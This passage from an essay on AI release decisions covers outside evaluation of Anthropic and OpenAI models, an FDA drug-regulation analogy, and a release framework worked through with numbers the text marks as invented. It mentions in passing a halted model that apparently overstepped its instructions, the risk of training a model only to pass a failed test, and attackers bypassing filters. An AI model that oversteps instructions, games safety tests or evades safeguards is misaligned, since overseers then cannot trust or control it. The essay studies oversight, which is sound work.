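The company's judgment still deserves some weight. Its staff know the model better than anyone else does, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given up revenue by holding models back. But outsiders can't tell from those decisions whether a company should have held back other models too.

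### METR's review of a survey of 16 employees

The research group METR examined in detail Anthropic's reasoning for a claim in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the field Anthropic knows best and treats as an early indicator for the others.

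Anthropic's models had already saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems with the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer.

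Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the others hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even so, when a company questions only the alarming answers, the result can only become less alarming. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and opening, that their answers would help decide whether the model reached a higher safety level.

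METR doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its earlier trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It writes that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. In a separate review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) also drew confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident.

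That evidence came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6. Before the launch, a reviewer who saw only Anthropic's case would have had to reject it, even though its conclusion was probably true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has responded to the charge that it judges itself by letting outsiders see information it can't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. In September 2026 the company therefore promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By October six METR staff had Anthropic's equipment and a workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

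Embedding evaluators inside AI companies matters because many dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach. Much of the risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models and how it reacts when something looks wrong, and an outsider with access only to the model can't observe either.

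METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what such access can add. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference matters because a doubling is part of the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

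METR published its assessment on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded from it a day later that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's work therefore let someone outside both the company and the assessment team reach a firmer conclusion than the company had published.

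The public still had to take much of the assessment on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was free to disclose the redactions, though, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report, and suggests that Congress should demand the full version. A public authority could read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

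*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, which would answer the complaint about authority if the law protected their access.

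Evaluators' financial interests raise a separate problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it. But one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent work.

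OpenAI's programme is more limited. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results for such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

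Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. He thinks Goodfire's part, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks more like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

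The terms of outside review have improved somewhat. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report and the August review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it let both appear without redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, and none of them had the right to approve it. METR cautions, however, that it did not design that pilot to provide robust accountability.

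Evaluators on these terms can inform a decision but not control it. Transluce may take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but its published terms don't let it stop a launch. A company may also leave its existing oversight powers unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

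### Scientists' reactions to the halted launch

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision in September to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but objected to OpenAI making it alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release after poor safety results, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. He also warned against simply training a model to pass the test it had failed, since the underlying fault could remain.

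Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered the halt one small step and called for enforceable, government-led rules. He was less interested in a slowdown and thought that the more companies talked about one, the less changed.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. That comparison fits a model that oversteps its instructions better than it fits a small rise in capability, because regulators do let carmakers sell a car that is slightly faster and slightly more dangerous than last year's. Baronchelli also conceded that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

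### How drug regulators weigh benefit and risk

Medicine has an established system in which a company gathers the evidence and a regulator decides. In the US, the manufacturer runs and pays for the trials, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the data itself and can refuse approval. Its reviewers work under four headings: the seriousness of the condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. Under each heading they record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions and reasons.

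The history of the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab (Tysabri) shows how the parts work together. The disease can leave people severely disabled, and older drugs reduced relapses by only about a third. Natalizumab reduced them by about two-thirds. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of data from trials that were still running.

Three months later the manufacturers suspended sales because patients had developed PML, a rare brain infection that often kills. A check of about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials found three cases, or roughly one in 1,000. Patients told the FDA's advisers that they would accept that risk. In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back only for patients and doctors who enrolled in a programme that watched for early signs of infection. Later follow-up showed that the danger was concentrated in people who carried a particular virus and took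 the drug for a long time, and a blood test now helps doctors identify them.

An AI developer could copy much of this by describing the need a new model meets, comparing the model with the one people already have, restricting access while the danger is uncertain, and relaxing or tightening the restrictions as evidence arrives. Anthropic did some of these things with Fable 5. The main difference is that the FDA requires a manufacturer to show that its drug works, but no regulator requires a developer to show that a new model helps anyone.

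Drug regulation has its own biases. Manufacturers' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work. Officials also get more blame for approving a drug that kills people than for delaying one that would have saved lives, because the victims of a delay are hard to identify.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Patients who took natalizumab could weigh a 1 in 1,000 chance of PML against their own disease. A regulator can't leave the equivalent decision about an AI model to its users, because most of the people at risk from its misuse haven't agreed to that risk.

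Attackers can also adapt to a model's safeguards, whereas a side effect such as PML doesn't adapt to the monitoring programme. They can try new prompts every day, share those that work and move to whichever model has the weakest filters, so a safeguard that passed its tests in June may fail in July.

Opioid painkillers are the closest exception. People who misused Opana ER crushed and snorted it. When the manufacturer changed the pill to make this harder, many users began injecting it instead, which spread HIV and hepatitis C. In 2017 the FDA asked the manufacturer to stop selling the drug because the damage from misuse outweighed the benefit to patients. A regulator can therefore count harm from people who defeat a safeguard, but here the FDA had years of data on overdoses and infections.

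AI catastrophes are too rare to count in a trial. A drug trial of 3,000 people can detect a danger that affects one patient in 1,000, but no trial can observe an added 0.001 catastrophes a year. The timing also differs, because the FDA normally takes six to ten months to review a new drug that people may use for decades, while Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 after about two months.

### Defining the comparison

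A release framework must first specify which options the developer has to compare, because releasing a model with filters can look excellent compared with not releasing it but poor compared with waiting three months. The list should be short and fixed, since critics can always think of one more delay or safeguard, and an open-ended list would let them block any release. It could have four options: keeping the old model, releasing the new one with the safeguards now available, restricting it to vetted users, or waiting for a stated time. Publishing the weights needs a separate entry because nobody can reverse it.

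The framework must also set one baseline for both risks and benefits, so that a developer can't pick a flattering one for each. Any single baseline is somewhat artificial, since a rival may release an equally capable model a week later. The developer could report its estimates against both today's tools and those available on a fixed past date, as long as the framework specifies in advance which comparison governs which decision.

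The framework must next specify uplift and its uncertainty, since a test score alone doesn't measure expected harm. The complaint about false precision is most serious here. "An uplift of 1.1" sounds like a measurement when it may be a guess, and a committee could argue over decimals while overlooking a danger nobody has modelled. Ziosi and colleagues worry that simplified risk scores could encourage people to consider a question settled too early.

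A risk estimate expressed in words is still a guess. When Anthropic published its odds for novel biological weapons, Mowshowitz could name the steps whose probabilities he thought were too low and explain why. He could not have done that if Anthropic had only called the risk "low". A framework can require a range instead of a single figure, along with the value within that range at which the decision would change.

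The added benefit needs an estimate for a similar reason. If a developer may declare that benefits justify the risk, every release will pass. Saunders wants benefits and risks estimated with equal rigour, and a wide margin between them, since a small mistake could reverse the conclusion if the benefit is only 1.1 times the harm. He suggests that ten times might be enough if the developer is confident it isn't making tenfold errors. Counting benefits is dangerous because a popular product can justify almost any risk. If fifty million people each gain a little, the total is large and fairly reliable, and it may outweigh a catastrophe whose probability somebody has set too low.

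### Limits and credit for safeguards

That danger is the reason for an absolute limit, a level of residual risk at which a release must stop whatever its benefits. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI limit would be partly arbitrary, and it could block a model that would have saved more lives than it endangered. A framework could allow an exception when a release reduces at least as much risk elsewhere, a rule engineers call "globally at least equivalent". The rule works when a model causes and prevents the same kind of harm, but nobody has a good way to weigh hacked companies against infected people.

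Small increases multiply, so the framework needs a cap on the total increase since a fixed date as well as a limit on each release. A badly designed cap could encourage developers to save up improvements and release them in one large jump, when small steps would give everyone more time to learn. Setting the cap per year, not per number of releases, would reduce that incentive.

The credit a developer gets for safeguards can decide whether a release is justified, because the break-even uplift depends heavily on how much harm those safeguards stop. A framework should base that credit on what outside testers have confirmed for every route into the model, including those that contractors use. It should also require a safety margin like the one in the EU Code of Practice, since Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this out. However, developers will put less effort into new safeguards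 if untested ones earn no credit. Partial credit for plausible but unproven safeguards would preserve some of the incentive.

### Proof, authority and review

The framework must specify who bears the burden of proof, and so whose case fails when the evidence is inadequate. Placing that burden on the developer makes sense because it controls the evidence and profits from the release. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. A safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, is near the top. A demonstrated danger that the developer has patched without understanding it ranks much lower, and an impression that the model seems fine ranks last. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technologies, can create false confidence when the risks are hard to model.

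METR's review shows that Opus 4.6 would have failed a strict burden of proof on Anthropic's evidence alone, and users would have gone without a model whose risk METR now considers very low. The burden should therefore be heavier when the potential harm is greater and when a mistake would be harder to reverse.

The framework must also name the person who decides and anyone who can overrule them. An outside authority removes the developer's conflict of interest but may be slow, short of expertise and, like a drug regulator, too afraid of mistakes that make headlines. One compromise is to let an outside body veto any release that breaks the limit or lacks adequate evidence, and let the developer weigh benefits against risks below the limit. The developer would still have a motive to bias its estimates, so the outside body would need access to the same evidence.

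A company should set the triggers for withdrawing a model in its release plan before launch, because afterwards it has revenue to protect and customers who depend on the model. Triggers might include a repeatable way around the filters or a new trial that finds a much higher uplift. A crude trigger can cause an unnecessary withdrawal. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't reproduce. Before a full withdrawal, someone should check whether the discovery gives attackers anything new. Triggers also give companies a reason not to look for problems, so a framework has to require a minimum amount of monitoring.

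Finally, the framework should set a date for a review that compares the forecasts with what happened. The review would improve the next release decision even if, as developers may object, the model is obsolete by then. For example, a company that expected its filters to stop 90% of attacks and found that they stopped 60% should not claim 90% again.

### The example decided

All the entries below are invented, but each one is specific enough for someone to dispute.

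| Requirement | Entry for the new version of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Options | Keep only the old version; release now without filters; release now with filters; wait three months for better filters |
| Baseline | The old version, which stays available, for both risks and benefits |
| Uplift | Between 1.03 and 2, with 1.1 as the best guess |
| Added benefit | $5 per user per month, or $3 billion a year |
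| Absolute limit | 0.0005 added catastrophes a year from one release, after safeguards |
| Cap on accumulated increases | 0.001 a year since a fixed date, half of it already used |
| Credit for safeguards | 90% of added harm now, or 99% after three more months |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the release stays within the limits at every plausible uplift |
| Decision-maker and veto | The developer decides, but a regulator can veto a release that breaks a limit |
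| Withdrawal | A repeatable way around the filters, or a trial that finds an uplift above 1.5 |
| Later review | After six months |

With filters that stop 90% of the harm, an uplift of 1.1 adds 0.0001 catastrophes a year, which is within both limits. An uplift of 2 adds 0.001, which exceeds both. The developer can't rule out an uplift of 2, so the regulator would veto an immediate release. With the better filters, even an uplift of 2 adds only 0.0001.

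Using the expected value leads to the same decision. The assumptions in the next table are average damage of $5.5 trillion, a model that becomes obsolete after a year, and filters that reduce the benefit to users by 5%.

| Option | Net benefit if uplift is 1.1 | Net benefit if uplift is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the old version | $0 | $0 |
| Release now without filters | −$2.5 billion | −$52 billion |
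| Release now with filters | +$2.3 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| Wait three months for better filters | +$2.1 billion | +$1.7 billion |

Waiting costs $0.2 billion more than a filtered release now if the uplift is 1.1, but $4.4 billion less if it is 2. The developer should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of the higher uplift is above about 4.5%.

How the tested skill fits into an attack is unknown, and learning this could reverse the verdict. If an attacker needs the skill once and can keep trying, the uplift is near the bottom of the range, and the developer should release the filtered version now. If an attacker needs it five times in a row, the uplift is a factor of about 2. The developer could investigate by giving novices a harmless project with several such steps, with some novices using the old version and others the new one. The trial would have to be much larger than the 2025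 laboratory study to detect a doubling reliably.

The size of a catastrophe matters just as much, but no trial can measure it. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected-value rule favours a filtered release now unless the developer is about 75% sure that the uplift is 2. If it would cost $10 trillion, the rule favours waiting even if the uplift is 1.1. A smaller benefit could also change the result. If users gain only $1 a month each, a filtered release now is worth about $20 million at an uplift of 1.1, while waiting is worth nearly $390 million.
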